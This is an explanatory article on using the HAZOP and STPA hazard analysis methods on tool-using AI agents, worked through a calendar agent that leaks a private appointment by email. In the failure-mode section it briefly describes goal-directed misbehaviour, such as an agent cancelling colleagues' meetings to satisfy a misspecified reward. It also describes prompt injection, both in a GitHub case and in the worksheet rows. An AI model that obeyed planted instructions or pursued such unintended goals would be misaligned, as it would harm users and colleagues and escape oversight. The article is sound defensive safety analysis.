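# Hazard Analysis of AI Agents with HAZOP and STPA

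## What is an AI agent, and what should a hazard analysis find in it?

Hazard analysis is the branch of safety engineering concerned with finding how a system could cause harm before it does. In one method, the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team goes through a design part by part, using guide words such as NO, MORE or LATE to look for departures from what the designers intended. In a newer method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), analysts start from a diagram of who or what commands what, and look for commands that would cause harm in some situation. STPA's originator, the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson, reports that it is widely used in aviation, defence and the car industry, but less in chemical plants, where HAZOP is common (Leveson, 2026, in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*).

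An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, choosing and calling tools and reading their results until a task is done. A language model is a neural network that has learned from large amounts of text to predict the next word. Companies now use agents to write software, answer customers and arrange meetings. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), by cybersecurity agencies from five countries, tells organisations that adopt agents to anticipate what could go wrong. How they should do this is less settled. Nuclear engineers and designers of flight controls have structured techniques for anticipating hazards, but the *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026), a survey of research priorities, notes that few people yet use such techniques to assess AI.

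### The agent loop

An AI agent differs from a chatbot mostly in the ordinary program around the model, which can query the model repeatedly instead of stopping after one answer. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the steps for Codex, OpenAI's agent for writing software. The program combines the user's request, some standing instructions and a list of available tools into one long text, the prompt. The model reads the prompt and produces either a message for the user or a request to call a tool, such as one that lists the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool, the program runs it, adds the result to the end of the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model writes a message instead of a tool request. One user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

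Engineers usually say that the model "plans" its next step. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, use the word only to mean that the model writes text we would call a plan if a person had written it. They also distinguish agents from workflows, in which a programmer fixes the order of the steps in advance. In an agent, the model chooses the order while the task is running, and it may choose differently next time because its text depends partly on chance. Nobody can therefore list every possible sequence by reading the code.

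The prompt also combines the user's wishes, the operator's rules and whatever the tools return in a single text, so a sentence in an email that the agent has just opened can affect every later step. When the prompt nears the model's length limit, Codex replaces the history with a shorter version. Reid and colleagues warn that agents may lose track of earlier instructions as a conversation gets longer.

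A tool is any function that the program can run when the model calls it. Examples are searching the web, querying a database, running a command on the computer and sending an email. Each tool has a name, a description and a set of inputs. Many tools come from outside suppliers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to other software.

Permissions determine what the tools may do, such as which folders the agent can write to, whether it can reach the internet and when it has to ask the user first. How these limits are enforced matters a great deal, because a limit stated only in the prompt works only as long as the model follows it. Codex's program describes the limits to the model in a message, and it also runs its own command-line tool in a sandbox, a restricted environment that blocks forbidden actions whatever the model writes. Bolin points out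 that the sandbox does not cover tools that arrive through MCP, which have to provide their own guardrails. The usual advice is least privilege, which the Singapore AI Safety Institute explains as giving an agent the minimum it needs for the current task and adjusting this as the task changes.

An agent's mistake can take effect before anyone has a chance to catch it. A chatbot's wrong answer does harm when somebody believes it and acts on it, but an agent may already have changed a file or placed an order. These actions are its real output, and its closing message to the user is only a report of them, which may be wrong. Some actions can't be undone, such as sending an email to forty people.

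### Losses, hazards and failure modes

Safety engineers distinguish between a loss and a hazard. A loss is an outcome that the people affected by a system find unacceptable. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) includes death, injury, property damage, mission failure and leaks of sensitive information in its definition. A hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss under the worst surrounding conditions.

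Their example is a nuclear power plant. Whether a release of radioactive material kills anyone depends on the wind and on how close the nearest town is. Engineers cannot control the wind and usually cannot control the town's location, but they can control the release, so the release is the hazard and the deaths are the loss. For an agent, a comparable hazard would be confidential data in a message to someone outside the firm. The recipient may delete the message unread, but the firm cannot control that.

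Leveson and Thomas add that a hazard should not name a faulty component, a rule that is also useful for AI. "Brake failure" is a possible cause of a hazard, and an analyst who records it as the hazard will tend to overlook other ways the vehicle could end up in the same dangerous state. "The model hallucinates" has the same defect, because it names one cause without describing the dangerous state.

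A failure mode is a distinct way a deployment can go wrong, whether or not any part is broken. Reid and colleagues distinguish it from a risk, which also includes how likely the failure is and how bad its consequences would be. Analysts therefore identify failure modes first and rank them later.

A system can fail even when none of its parts is broken. Leveson and Thomas describe a case from the coast of Washington state, where car ferries connect the islands with the mainland. A local rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. Customers drove onto the ferry and switched off their engines, and when the ferry sailed, the devices disabled the cars. The ferry system stood still until enough tow trucks had arrived to clear the decks. No component of the cars had failed. The device had done what its makers wanted, and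 it would have passed a test on its own.

The 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant at Moerdijk in the Netherlands followed the same pattern with worse results. Operators were warming up a reactor after maintenance when the heating liquid reacted with the catalyst and produced gas. An automatic protection system closed the line to the flare to keep liquid out of it, which also trapped the gas. The pressure rose faster than the relief valves could release it, the reactor burst, and the blast hit two people working opposite the unit. As Leveson stresses, the protective equipment worked as designed. She has a stake in this argument because she developed STPA to address the problem, but the sequence of events does not depend on her method.

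Agents are prone to this sort of problem because their value lies in combining tools that different people wrote for different purposes. In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) attribute the risk less to single tool calls than to how calls, data and context combine.

The main alternative to analysing a design is red teaming, which tests a running system by trying to make it misbehave. A hazard analysis can begin before the agent is built, using only a diagram and a list of tools.

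### The calendar agent

Doshi and colleagues also illustrate their application of STPA with an agent small enough to examine in full. It has three tools and resolves scheduling conflicts after each change to a user's calendar. A fixed program could do this only badly, because most conflicts have no single right solution. One can delay a meeting, cancel it or find another slot, and the other participants may have views. An agent can write to them and negotiate.

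| Tool | What it does | What it gives the agent |
|---|---|---|
| list_events | Lists all events with their details | Sight of the whole calendar, private entries included |
| update_event | Modifies the details of an event | The power to change other people's plans as well as the user's |
| send_email | Sends an email to an address | A way to pass on anything the agent has read |

The user owns the calendar and wants conflicts to disappear with little effort. The other attendees never chose to use the agent, but they depend on it for correct and timely notice of changes. The data are the events' times, places, titles and descriptions, and a title can be as sensitive as a medical file. The basic design permits the agent to use all three tools at every step and has no built-in rule about which details may go into an email.

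Doshi and colleagues describe a case in which a user adds an event titled "STD treatment appointment" to their calendar for the next day, from noon to one o'clock. The agent finds an hour-long work meeting with a colleague, Bob, at noon and asks whether to move it to three. The user agrees, so the agent moves the meeting and emails the user's colleagues about the change, but the email reveals the private appointment. No attacker was involved, and the user had consented to the new time but not to the wording of the email.

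The conversation is invented, but the problem is realistic. The AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea gave three agents twelve routine office and personal tasks, with no attacker in any of them. One task closely resembles the calendar case. The agent has to schedule a follow-up meeting with another company and send out a summary of the last one, using notes that include a question about whether to sue that company. Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, report that between 15% and 58% of runs were both fully correct and fully safe, depending on the agent, the set of tasks and which institute's test environment was used.

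An agent can do its task correctly and still be unsafe. In a task about a delayed laptop order, a pushy customer asks for the supplier's name and prices, which the agent must not disclose. In Singapore's runs, two of the three agents met every correctness criterion every time but did not meet all the safety criteria in any run. The testers also had to count the runs in which an agent never reached the risky step, because an agent that fails early leaks nothing and so looks safe.

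The calendar agent is an easy test for a hazard analysis. Doshi and colleagues chose a narrow agent because it is hard to write precise safety requirements for one that can do almost anything. A method that misses the leaked appointment here is unlikely to find similar hazards in a general-purpose assistant. Finding the leak is weaker evidence that a method would work on such an assistant, because the calendar agent's three tools can be combined in only a few ways.

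### Five classes of failure mode

To compare methods, it helps to sort failure modes by what produces them, since two identical leaks may need quite different remedies.

Model error, the most familiar class, occurs when the model misreads, forgets or misjudges something the task required it to get right. Reid and colleagues imagine a forecasting agent that analyses a market well but misreads "10.5K units" on a bar chart as "105K". A purchasing agent then accepts the figure without checking it and rush-orders materials for 105,000 units.

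An unsafe combination of correct steps is a sequence that causes harm even though each step works as intended. In one task set by Baek and colleagues, agents had to move configuration files from a private code repository to a public one. The task required reading and publishing the files, but they contained passwords and access keys. Two of the agents met every criterion for correctness, but no agent met all the safety criteria in more than a tenth of its runs.

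Hostile input is text or data that an outsider plants to steer the agent. Its best-known form is prompt injection, in which the agent wrongly follows text in its input as an instruction. Doshi and colleagues cite a case on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, in which planted instructions led an agent to read files from a private repository and publish their contents in a public one.

A lapse by people or organisations is a failure by those who build, deploy or supervise the agent. The Singapore AI Safety Institute relays a warning from Huawei's cloud business about OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent. Some users run it directly on their own machines with all their permissions, so an attacker who takes over the agent also takes over the machine. Huawei advises them not to grant permissions with a single click to save time.

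Goal-directed misbehaviour is harmful action that an agent chooses because it serves a goal its operators did not intend. For example, if training had rewarded the calendar agent for a short list of conflicts, it might cancel the meetings of whichever colleagues complain least, even though it had read the calendar correctly, its tools worked and nobody had attacked it. In July 2025 Reid and colleagues wrote little about such behaviour because they judged that most of the risk to organisations then came from agents that were not capable enough. A year later the Singapore AI Safety Institute included "emergent goal shift" in its table of agentic hazards. It warned that an agent which pursues an unintended objective effectively can do more harm than a system that does not act on its own, because people have fewer chances to step in.

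These classes overlap. An agent that publishes a password has arguably also made a model error, since a careful employee would have noticed the password, and an agent that obeys a planted instruction has misjudged whom to obey. When two classes fit, it is more useful to choose the class that names the cause a safeguard would have to remove.

A team can fill a spreadsheet with entries such as "the agent may disclose private data" without making anyone safer. For each failure mode, HAZOP or STPA should therefore find the problem before deployment, when changing the design is still fairly easy, and lead to a usable safeguard, such as a narrower permission, a check that runs before the tool does, or a duty for a named person. A usable safeguard must also let the agent do its work. Taking send_email away from the calendar agent would stop the leak, but the agent could then no longer email Bob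 about a change to his noon meeting.

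## How does HAZOP work, and what does it find in an AI agent?

HAZOP began in the British chemical industry. In the early 1960s Ken Gee, a production manager at Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), took a technique the company used for questioning management decisions and applied it to the design of a new phenol plant. According to SCI's *Safety first* (2016), a team of three met three days a week for four months to look for possible deviations and their consequences. Flavell-While reports in *Trevor Kletz* that the study found many hazards and operating problems that nobody would otherwise have foreseen.

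ICI wanted a formal method because the quality of its design reviews depended too heavily on who was on the team, according to ASEMS's *HAZOP*, a guidance page from the UK Ministry of Defence. Crawley's *HAZOP, Yesterday, Today, Tomorrow* (2018) dates the first trial of the full method, on a boiler plant, to 1968. ICI's H. G. Lawley published the first open paper in 1974. That same year, an explosion at the Flixborough chemical works in England killed 28 people, and the first HAZOP course for outsiders, held soon afterwards, was full. The name first appeared in print in 1983, in a book by the ICI safety adviser Trevor Kletz. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published an international standard, IEC 61882, in 2001. The current edition is *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (IEC, 2016).

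### The procedure

A HAZOP team consists of a leader, a recorder and specialists who know the system in different ways, such as a designer and an operator. The leader keeps the discussion going but should not supply the answers. Crawley, who has long experience with such meetings, thinks a leader who names a hazard from memory will discourage the team from looking for others.

The team first divides the design into parts, usually called nodes, that are small enough for someone to state each one's design intent, meaning what it should do. The team then lists the node's parameters, such as flow or pressure, and combines each with the guide words to form deviations. For example, NO and "flow" give "no flow". If a deviation is credible, the team asks what could cause it, what the consequences would be and which safeguards already exist. It then decides whether to recommend an action, and the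 recorder enters everything in a worksheet.

ASEMS gives an example in which a pump moves fuel from a tanker to a ship through a hose. "No flow" could occur if someone left the pump's inlet valve closed. The pump would then run dry and might break and leak fuel into the sea. The existing safeguards are the operator's training and a stop button, and the worksheet recommends adding a device that switches off a dry pump. "Reverse flow" is less obvious, but fuel could siphon back out and spill when the crew disconnect the hose, so the worksheet recommends a one-way valve.

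The guide words are generic, but they make people who know about pumps or fuel consider cases they would otherwise skip. Crawley recalls that on the Clyde oil platform in the 1980s, the guide word AS WELL AS led a team to notice that a pipe for venting gas during drilling would erode at its bends, and the engineers changed the design.

### Guide words for messages and tool calls

HAZOP can treat the messages between an AI agent's user, model and tools as nodes, in place of pipes, since IEC's definition of a part covers individual signals in a control system and steps in a procedure. In *Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML*, Guiochet (2016) interpreted the guide words for messages between people and robots, including a walking aid that helps elderly patients stand up. Most of his interpretations also apply to tool calls.

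| Guide word | General meaning | For a message or tool call |
|---|---|---|
| NO | Nothing of the intent happens | The agent never makes the call, or the message never arrives |
| MORE | Quantitative increase | The agent repeats the call, writes to too many people or enters too high a value |
| LESS | Quantitative decrease | The agent makes too few calls, leaves out a recipient or enters too low a value |
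| AS WELL AS | The intent plus something extra | The message contains additional material, or a second call accompanies the right one |
| PART OF | Only some of the intent | The message lacks a necessary detail, or the agent makes only some of a set of calls |
| REVERSE | The logical opposite | Two calls run in the opposite order, or sender and receiver swap roles |
| OTHER THAN | Complete substitution | The agent calls the wrong tool or writes to the wrong person |
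| EARLY | Too soon by the clock | A reminder goes out a day ahead of its date |
| LATE | Too late by the clock | A notice arrives when the meeting is over |
| BEFORE | Too soon in the sequence | The agent acts before the user has approved |
| AFTER | Too late in the sequence | The agent checks for conflicts once it has already moved the meeting |

Some guide words overlap. Sending forty copies of an email is a case of MORE, and sending one copy that includes a private sentence is a case of AS WELL AS, but an analyst could file an unwanted second email under either. Guiochet does not consider this a problem, because the aim is to list hazards and it doesn't matter which word led to each one.

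### A worksheet for the calendar agent

There appears to be no published HAZOP of a language-model agent that uses tools. *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) lists HAZOP among risk-management strategies for systems built on language models. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Conmy and colleagues, 2022) adapts the method and some of its guide words to an underwater robot with a machine-learning component. *AI-assisted HAZOP* (Fulford, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2025) studies whether a language model could help produce a HAZOP, in this case of a portable water production system. A worksheet for the calendar agent therefore can't be compared with a real study. It can illustrate how the method works on an agent, but not what a full team would find.

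The calendar agent divides naturally into five nodes. Each needs an intent that its designer might plausibly have written.

| Node | Design intent |
|---|---|
| User to model | The user's edits and answers tell the agent what to do |
| Calendar to model | The result of list_events gives the model current information about events, and no instructions |
| Model to update_event | The agent makes one change to the right event, once the user has agreed |
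| Model to send_email | After each change, every other attendee promptly receives one email with that event's time, place, title and description |
| Model to user | The agent's questions and reports let the user make an informed decision |

The intent for send_email follows two requirements that Doshi and colleagues wrote for this agent. One limits notification emails to essential event details unless the user explicitly authorises more, and the other requires prompt notice to all other attendees. Writing the intents also reveals a gap before anyone has used a guide word. The agent should be able to negotiate by email, but none of its three tools reads the replies.

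Five parameters are enough for a first pass: content, recipient, timing, number and authority. Authority here means whose wishes a message may carry out, and how far. The worksheet below shows eight of the resulting rows. It has no column for existing safeguards because the basic design has only one, the user's agreement to a new time.

| Node | Parameter and guide word | Deviation and possible cause | Consequence | Possible action |
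|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model to send_email | Content, AS WELL AS | The email mentions a second event, because list_events returned the whole calendar and the model explained why the meeting moved | Colleagues learn of a medical appointment | Hide other events from the model while it writes the email, or use a fixed template |
| Calendar to model | Authority, REVERSE | Text in an event's description acts as an instruction, because data and instructions share one prompt | Anyone who can send the user an invitation can steer the agent | Let a separate program check each tool call and block emails to non-attendees |
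| Calendar to model | Timing, LATE | The model uses an old list, because someone has edited the calendar since | The agent moves a meeting into a slot that is no longer free | Read the calendar again just before each update |
| Model to update_event | Content, OTHER THAN | The agent changes the wrong event, because two have similar titles | An important meeting moves without anyone having asked | Show the user the exact event and keep a copy of the old entry |
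| Model to update_event | Number, MORE | The agent's own change counts as a new calendar edit and starts the agent again | One request sets off a chain of moved meetings and emails | Ignore the agent's own edits and cap the updates per request |
| Model to send_email | Recipient, LESS | One attendee receives no email, because the model overlooks a name | That person turns up at the old time | Compare the emails with the attendee list after each update |
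| Model to send_email | Timing, BEFORE | The email goes out before update_event runs, and the update then fails | The attendees expect one time and the calendar has another | Hold the email until the update has succeeded |
| Model to user | Content, PART OF | The agent asks about the new time but does not show the email | The user approves a message without having seen it | Show the draft together with the question |

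The first row is the leaked clinic appointment. Every tool worked in that case, so a search for broken parts would have found nothing. With AS WELL AS, the team has to ask what else an email might contain, and this is easier to answer because the intent lists the permitted details. Doshi and colleagues already had privacy in mind when they derived their requirements with an adapted form of STPA, so a HAZOP that borrows those requirements starts with part of the analysis done. Even a cruder intent, such as "tell the attendees the new time", would probably have been enough here, because a sentence about a clinic is plainly something extra.

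The second row is prompt injection. The model should act on the calendar, but in the reverse case, text in the calendar directs the model. Finding this problem depends more on the choice of parameters than on the guide word. Guiochet's parameters for messages are order, timing, sender and receiver, conditions, and contents, so a team that used them unchanged would have no row for authority. The team might still find the problem by applying AS WELL AS to contents and imagining event data that arrives with an instruction attached. IEC acknowledges that choosing parameters is partly subjective, and the choice here draws on an attack that security researchers had already described.

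Finding the loop in the fifth row depended less on hindsight, because Doshi and colleagues do not mention an agent that triggers itself. Their examples of what could go wrong are mistaken rescheduling, lost events and disclosed details. They describe an agent that runs after each calendar edit, and update_event makes such an edit, so the agent's own edit might start it again. Whether the loop can actually happen depends on how the programmer wrote the trigger. In a real meeting, the team would ask the designer, who could answer quickly.

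Most of the actions in the last column are ordinary program checks that work regardless of what the model writes. The actions in the first two rows are adapted from proposals by Doshi and colleagues, who want an independent program to intercept tool calls before they run.

All five nodes lie between the user, the model and the tools, so the worksheet leaves out the administrator who installs the agent and grants its permissions. If the administrator carelessly gave the agent full access to a computer, the mistake would not appear in any row. The team could add a node for the administrator, but no step in the procedure would lead them to do so.

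### How the number of prompts grows

Five nodes, five parameters and eleven guide words give 5 × 5 × 11 = 275 prompts, of which the worksheet has used eight. Many of the others are meaningless, such as "early content" and "reverse number". A reasonable sorting keeps seven guide words for content, six for recipient, five for authority, four for timing and three for number. This leaves 25 of the 55 prompts at each node, or 125 in all. The program also fixes the recipient at every node except send_email, which removes another 24. About 100 prompts remain, and the other 175 or so are meaningless or repeat another prompt. A different team would sort some prompts differently, but probably not many.

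At five minutes each, 100 prompts take a little over eight hours. Wasted prompts matter because they tire people. Crawley recalls that teams in the 1980s applied every guide word to every parameter, even where the result was meaningless, and objected when a leader left one out for good reason. He warns that mental fatigue can set in within five minutes, and says the leader should then stop the meeting. He and IEC both recommend that the leader decide beforehand which combinations apply.

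When the system is an agent, this selection can miss prompt injection. A leader from another branch of engineering who has never heard of it might well cross out the pairing of REVERSE with the authority of calendar data, because it looks like nonsense.

Guiochet counted how many prompts proved useful in three robot projects. For messages alone, the analysts considered the following numbers of deviations.

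| Project | Messages | Deviations considered | Deviations with a meaningful interpretation | Deviations that led to a recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHRIENDS, a mobile robot arm for factories | 91 | 1,397 | 589 | 274 |
| MIRAS, the walking aid | 52 | 676 | 163 | 85 |
| SAPHARI, a later factory robot | 122 | 2,196 | 87 | 36 |

The meaningful share fell from 42% in the first project to 4% in the last. Each project had a different analyst, so the drop may reflect differences between the analysts as much as between the robots. The workload was still manageable, as each study took one analyst less than half a month, with experts checking the results afterwards. In the walking-aid project, the method found every hazard identified in an earlier workshop and added others, such as the robot getting in the way of medical staff during an emergency.

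The calendar agent has one node per tool and two for the user, so each new tool adds 55 prompts. An agent with twenty tools would have 22 nodes and 1,210 prompts. Two of the robot studies each dealt with more prompts than that.

HAZOP is harder to apply to combinations of tools. Twenty tools form 380 ordered pairs in which the first tool's output could end up in the second's input. A team that treated each pair as a node would have 20,900 prompts, or more than 1,700 hours of meetings at five minutes per prompt. ASEMS also lists HAZOP's focus on single failures as a weakness. It suggests that combinations of events may need a more detailed technique such as fault tree analysis, which works backwards from an unwanted event to the sets of causes that could produce it.

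The calendar leak also comes from a combination of tools, since list_events supplies the private title and send_email passes it on. HAZOP can find it at a single node because the leak has to pass through send_email, where the team asks what might have added the extra text. The answer is easy to see with three tools, but with twenty the team would have to know what each of the other nineteen returns.

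### The need for a design intent

A HAZOP looks for deviations from what each node should do, so somebody has to write that down before the study can start. Qi and colleagues state the underlying assumption that a problem can arise only when something deviates from the intended design. IEC requires an accurate and complete description of the system before the study, and it leaves verifying the intent itself outside the study's scope. If the calendar agent's designers had written that every email should explain why the meeting moved, the sentence about the clinic would have matched the intent, and the team would not have flagged it under AS WELL AS. An agent with an aim of its own poses a further problem, because each of its messages may look exactly as intended.

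HAZOP's inventors could take the intent largely for granted because they designed the method for large plants that run in a steady state, where an engineer can give the right flow and pressure for each pipe. Batch processes, in which a plant works through a recipe, need more preparation. For these, ASEMS requires a list of every step in advance, with the condition for moving on to the next. An agent has no fixed order of steps, so it can't meet this requirement as a workflow can. Guiochet's robot studies describe order with diagrams that each show one possible scenario, but any set of such diagrams would cover only a sample of an agent's possible scenarios. The calendar worksheet avoids this problem by examining connections instead of steps, but as a result it reveals little about harm that builds up over a long sequence.

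A general-purpose assistant is even harder to analyze with HAZOP. Suppose it has a command line, a web browser and a mailbox, and its job is to do whatever the user asks. The model is then meant to send the command line any command that helps, so almost nothing counts as a deviation. Doshi and colleagues chose a narrow agent for much the same reason.

A team can still write intents for the assistant's permissions. "Commands change files only in the project folder" and "emails go only to people the user has named" are precise enough to apply guide words to, and a program can enforce them. But an agent that deletes the wrong file inside the project folder has still followed the first rule. An intent for each task would catch the deletion, but the user sets the task once the agent is in service, after the HAZOP meetings have ended.

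## How does STPA work, and which unsafe control actions does it find in an AI agent?

STPA starts from the harm to be avoided and works back to the commands that could cause it. Analysts need a list of unwanted outcomes rather than the statement of design intent used in HAZOP. STPA is based on STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), a general account of why accidents happen that Nancy Leveson published in 2004.

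### Accidents as failures of control

Engineers have traditionally described an accident as a chain of events. For example, moisture corrodes a tank, the metal weakens, the tank bursts, and the fragments injure someone. To prevent such accidents, engineers strengthen the parts or put barriers between one event and the next. Leveson argued in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* that the chain-of-events model doesn't suit software, because a program that contributes to an accident is usually doing exactly what its programmers intended.

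One of her examples is a chemical reactor in England. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst into the reactor and of cooling water to a condenser. The program was required to sound an alarm and leave all the controls as they were if a fault occurred anywhere in the plant. One day a sensor signaled low oil in a gearbox when the catalyst was already in the reactor and the computer had only just begun to increase the cooling water. The computer sounded the alarm and kept the water at its low rate, as required. The reactor overheated and discharged its contents into the air.

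No part had failed, but the design did not enforce the necessary constraint that enough cooling water must flow whenever there is catalyst in the reactor. In STAMP, safety consists of enforcing such constraints, and a broken part is only one way to violate them. Whether a command is safe also depends on the state of the whole system. Holding the controls steady is usually harmless, but it was disastrous in that minute. Similarly, whether it is safe for an AI agent to send an email depends on what the email contains and who will read it.

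Control loops enforce constraints. A controller, which may be a person, a program or an organisation, gives commands to a process and receives feedback about the result. It chooses commands using a process model, meaning what it takes to be true about the process. Accidents often begin when the process model is wrong. On the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft that NASA lost in 1999, sensors on the landing legs produced a false signal as the legs unfolded. The software registered a touchdown and shut off the engines 40 metres above the surface. Leveson and Thomas point out that this sensor noise was expected, but the software's requirements did not mention it.

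### Losses and hazards of the calendar agent

STPA has four steps. Analysts define the losses and hazards, draw the control structure, identify unsafe control actions, and work out the loss scenarios that could lead to them.

To find the losses, they ask who has a stake in the system and what each of these people values. Doshi and colleagues did this for the calendar agent by turning each value into its opposite. The user values privacy, so a leak of private information is a loss. Attendees value timely news, so late notice is another. A slightly longer list is useful here:

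- L-1: Someone learns private information about the user or another attendee.
- L-2: Someone misses a meeting or turns up for one that isn't taking place.
- L-3: The user's plans change against their wishes.

The hazards are states of the system that could lead to these losses. Leveson and Thomas recommend no more than about seven to ten hazards, and four are enough for this agent. They also advise against using the word "unsafe" in a hazard because it is too vague to identify the dangerous state.

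| Hazard | State of the system | Losses |
|---|---|---|
| H-1 | A message contains event details that its recipient should not see | L-1 |
| H-2 | The latest notice to an attendee does not match the calendar | L-2 |
| H-3 | The calendar contains a change that the user did not agree to | L-2, L-3 |
| H-4 | Two events overlap when they are due to start, and the user has not accepted the clash | L-2 |

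Reversing each hazard gives a constraint on the whole system. For H-1, the constraint is that no message may contain event details that its recipient should not see. The hazards and constraints do not depend on how the agent works, so a team could write them before choosing a model or any tools.

### The control structure

The control structure is a diagram with the greatest authority at the top. Arrows pointing down represent commands, and arrows pointing up represent feedback. For the calendar agent, the user is at the top, the agent is in the middle, and the calendar and the email system are side by side at the bottom.

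The user commands the agent by editing the calendar, which starts the agent, and by accepting or refusing its proposals. The agent sends questions and reports back to the user. It commands the calendar through update_event and the email system through send_email, and it gets feedback from the calendar through list_events. The agent is therefore both a controller and something the user controls. Leveson and Thomas describe airliner automation in the same way, since it commands the aircraft's physical systems and takes commands from the crew.

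Drawing the diagram already reveals some problems. An arrow runs from the agent down to the email system, but none comes back, the same gap that writing the HAZOP intents revealed. The user can also edit the calendar directly, so the calendar has two controllers, and either may miss a change the other has just made. The administrator who installs the agent also belongs above it in the diagram and can grant or withdraw its access to tools, but the basic design gives the administrator no feedback on how the agent is using that access.

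An arrow in the diagram means only that a command can be sent. Leveson and Thomas warn against assuming the command will be obeyed. The warning applies to language models, which may not follow their instructions.

The agent's request for confirmation is, strictly speaking, feedback, because it travels upwards to the user, over whom the agent has no authority. Leveson and Thomas make a similar point about pilots, who can get a response from air traffic control by declaring an emergency but don't control it. They add that mistakes about who controls whom rarely change the results much, because the last step also examines faulty feedback. The request still appears among the commands below because the agent decides when to make it, and much of the design's safety depends on that decision.

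### Unsafe control actions

An unsafe control action (UCA) is a command that leads to a hazard in some context. There are four types:

1. The controller does not give the command when it is necessary.
2. The controller gives the command when it should not, or gives it with the wrong content.
3. The controller gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order.
4. The command stops too soon or lasts too long.

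A well-formed UCA has five parts: the source, the type, the control action, the context and a link to a hazard. An example is "The agent (source) gives (type) the send_email command (control action) when the text includes an event that is private from the recipient (context) [H-1]". People most often get the context wrong. It has to describe the actual situation, not its result or what the controller thinks. "The agent sends an email that causes embarrassment" states a result, so it doesn't tell the designer which situation to prevent. "The agent sends an email because it thinks the event is public" gives a possible cause of the unsafe command instead of its context.

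The agent is the source of every UCA in the following table, and each cell gives the context and the hazard.

| Command | Not giving it is unsafe when | Giving it is unsafe when | The timing is unsafe when |
|---|---|---|---|
| update_event | UCA-1: the user has agreed to a new time [H-4] | UCA-2: the user has not agreed to this change [H-3]; UCA-3: the new slot is no longer free [H-4] | UCA-4: it comes after the clashing events have begun [H-4] |
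| send_email | UCA-5: an update has changed an event that the recipient attends [H-2] | UCA-6: the text includes an event that is private from the recipient [H-1]; UCA-7: the update it announces has not succeeded [H-2] | UCA-8: it arrives after a newer notice about the same event [H-2] |
| Request for confirmation | UCA-9: the email would include private details [H-1] | UCA-10: the request does not show the draft email [H-1]; UCA-11: the user has already had many requests about harmless changes [H-1, H-3] | UCA-12: it comes after update_event has run [H-3] |

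The fourth type has no column because none of the three commands has a duration. It does apply to the administrator, who might leave the agent's access in place long after the user stops needing it.

Asking the user can be unsafe (UCA-11), even though it seems cautious. Doshi and colleagues point out that people who get too many notifications become used to them and tire of them. A user who has approved twenty harmless changes may approve the next one without reading it.

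The user's commands to the agent need the same analysis. One UCA would be the user agreeing to a change when the draft email contains private details. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) contains a table of this kind for a software engineer who supervises an AI model. The engineer can shut the model down, and it would be unsafe to do so while the model is working normally or to fail to do so when it has stopped responding in the chat. The calendar agent's table has no row for shutdown because the agent's basic design does not give the user a stop command.

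Leveson and Thomas call the four types provably complete, because a controller either gives a command or doesn't, and a command it gives can be wrong in itself, in its timing or in its duration. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) divides them differently, using a six-item checklist that separates wrong order from wrong timing, on a system whose language models call other software. Completeness covers only the types, though, and they won't help an analyst think of contexts such as a user who is tired of being asked.

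### Eight contexts for one email

Context tables make the search for contexts more systematic. *An STPA Primer* (2013), in a chapter by John Thomas, explains them using the example of subway train doors. Opening the doors is safe or unsafe depending on whether the train is moving, whether there is an emergency and whether the train is at a platform. The analyst lists every combination of these conditions and judges whether it would be safe to give the command to open the doors in each one, and whether it would be safe not to.

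Three yes-or-no conditions give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 contexts for send_email. In the table below, "the event" means any event the email mentions, and "the update" means the change the email announces.

| Recipient attends the event | Event is private | Update succeeded | Is sending hazardous? | Is not sending hazardous? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes [H-2] |
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes [H-2] | No |
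| Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes [H-2] |
| Yes | No | No | Yes [H-2] | No |
| No | Yes | Yes | Yes [H-1] | No |
| No | Yes | No | Yes [H-1] | No |
| No | No | Yes | No | No |
| No | No | No | No | No |

The last two rows count as harmless because none of the four hazards covers a pointless email to a colleague about a public event. A team that listed wasted time as a loss would judge them differently. Doshi and colleagues are stricter and treat the details of every event as private from anyone who doesn't attend it, so the second column no longer matters and the table shrinks to three cases. The agent must write to attendees after a successful update, must not announce an update that has failed, and must not write to anyone else about the event.

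The table catches the leaked clinic appointment only because "the event" covers more than the meeting that the agent moved. Under the narrower definition, the email to Bob would fall in the third row, because he attends that meeting, it isn't private and the update succeeded, so the analyst would have judged the leaking email safe and even necessary. Under the wider definition, the email also falls in the fifth row because it mentions the clinic. Sending it is hazardous, but so is leaving Bob without notice. The subway table contains a similar conflict, because opening the doors of a moving train is dangerous but so is trapping passengers in a fire. The Primer suggests changing the design so that passengers can move to the next car while the train brakes. Similarly, the agent could send Bob a different email that mentions only his meeting.

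The table also reveals a flaw in one of the published rules for this agent. Doshi and colleagues require that one email to every attendee directly follow each call to update_event. Read literally, this includes failed calls, so a program that enforced the rule would notify attendees of changes that never happened every time a call failed. Limiting the rule to successful calls fixes this.

The eight rows are complete only for the three conditions the analyst chose. If the agent has already announced the new time and the update then fails, staying silent is hazardous because the attendees have the wrong time, but the table counts silence after a failed update as harmless. Adding a condition for earlier notices would fix this and double the table to 16 rows, and ten conditions would require 1,024 rows. The Primer suggests starting with broad conditions, merging rows where one condition makes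 no difference, and letting software fill in large tables from a few rules. Thomas reports that this has worked for tables with hundreds of rows.

### From an unsafe command to a constraint

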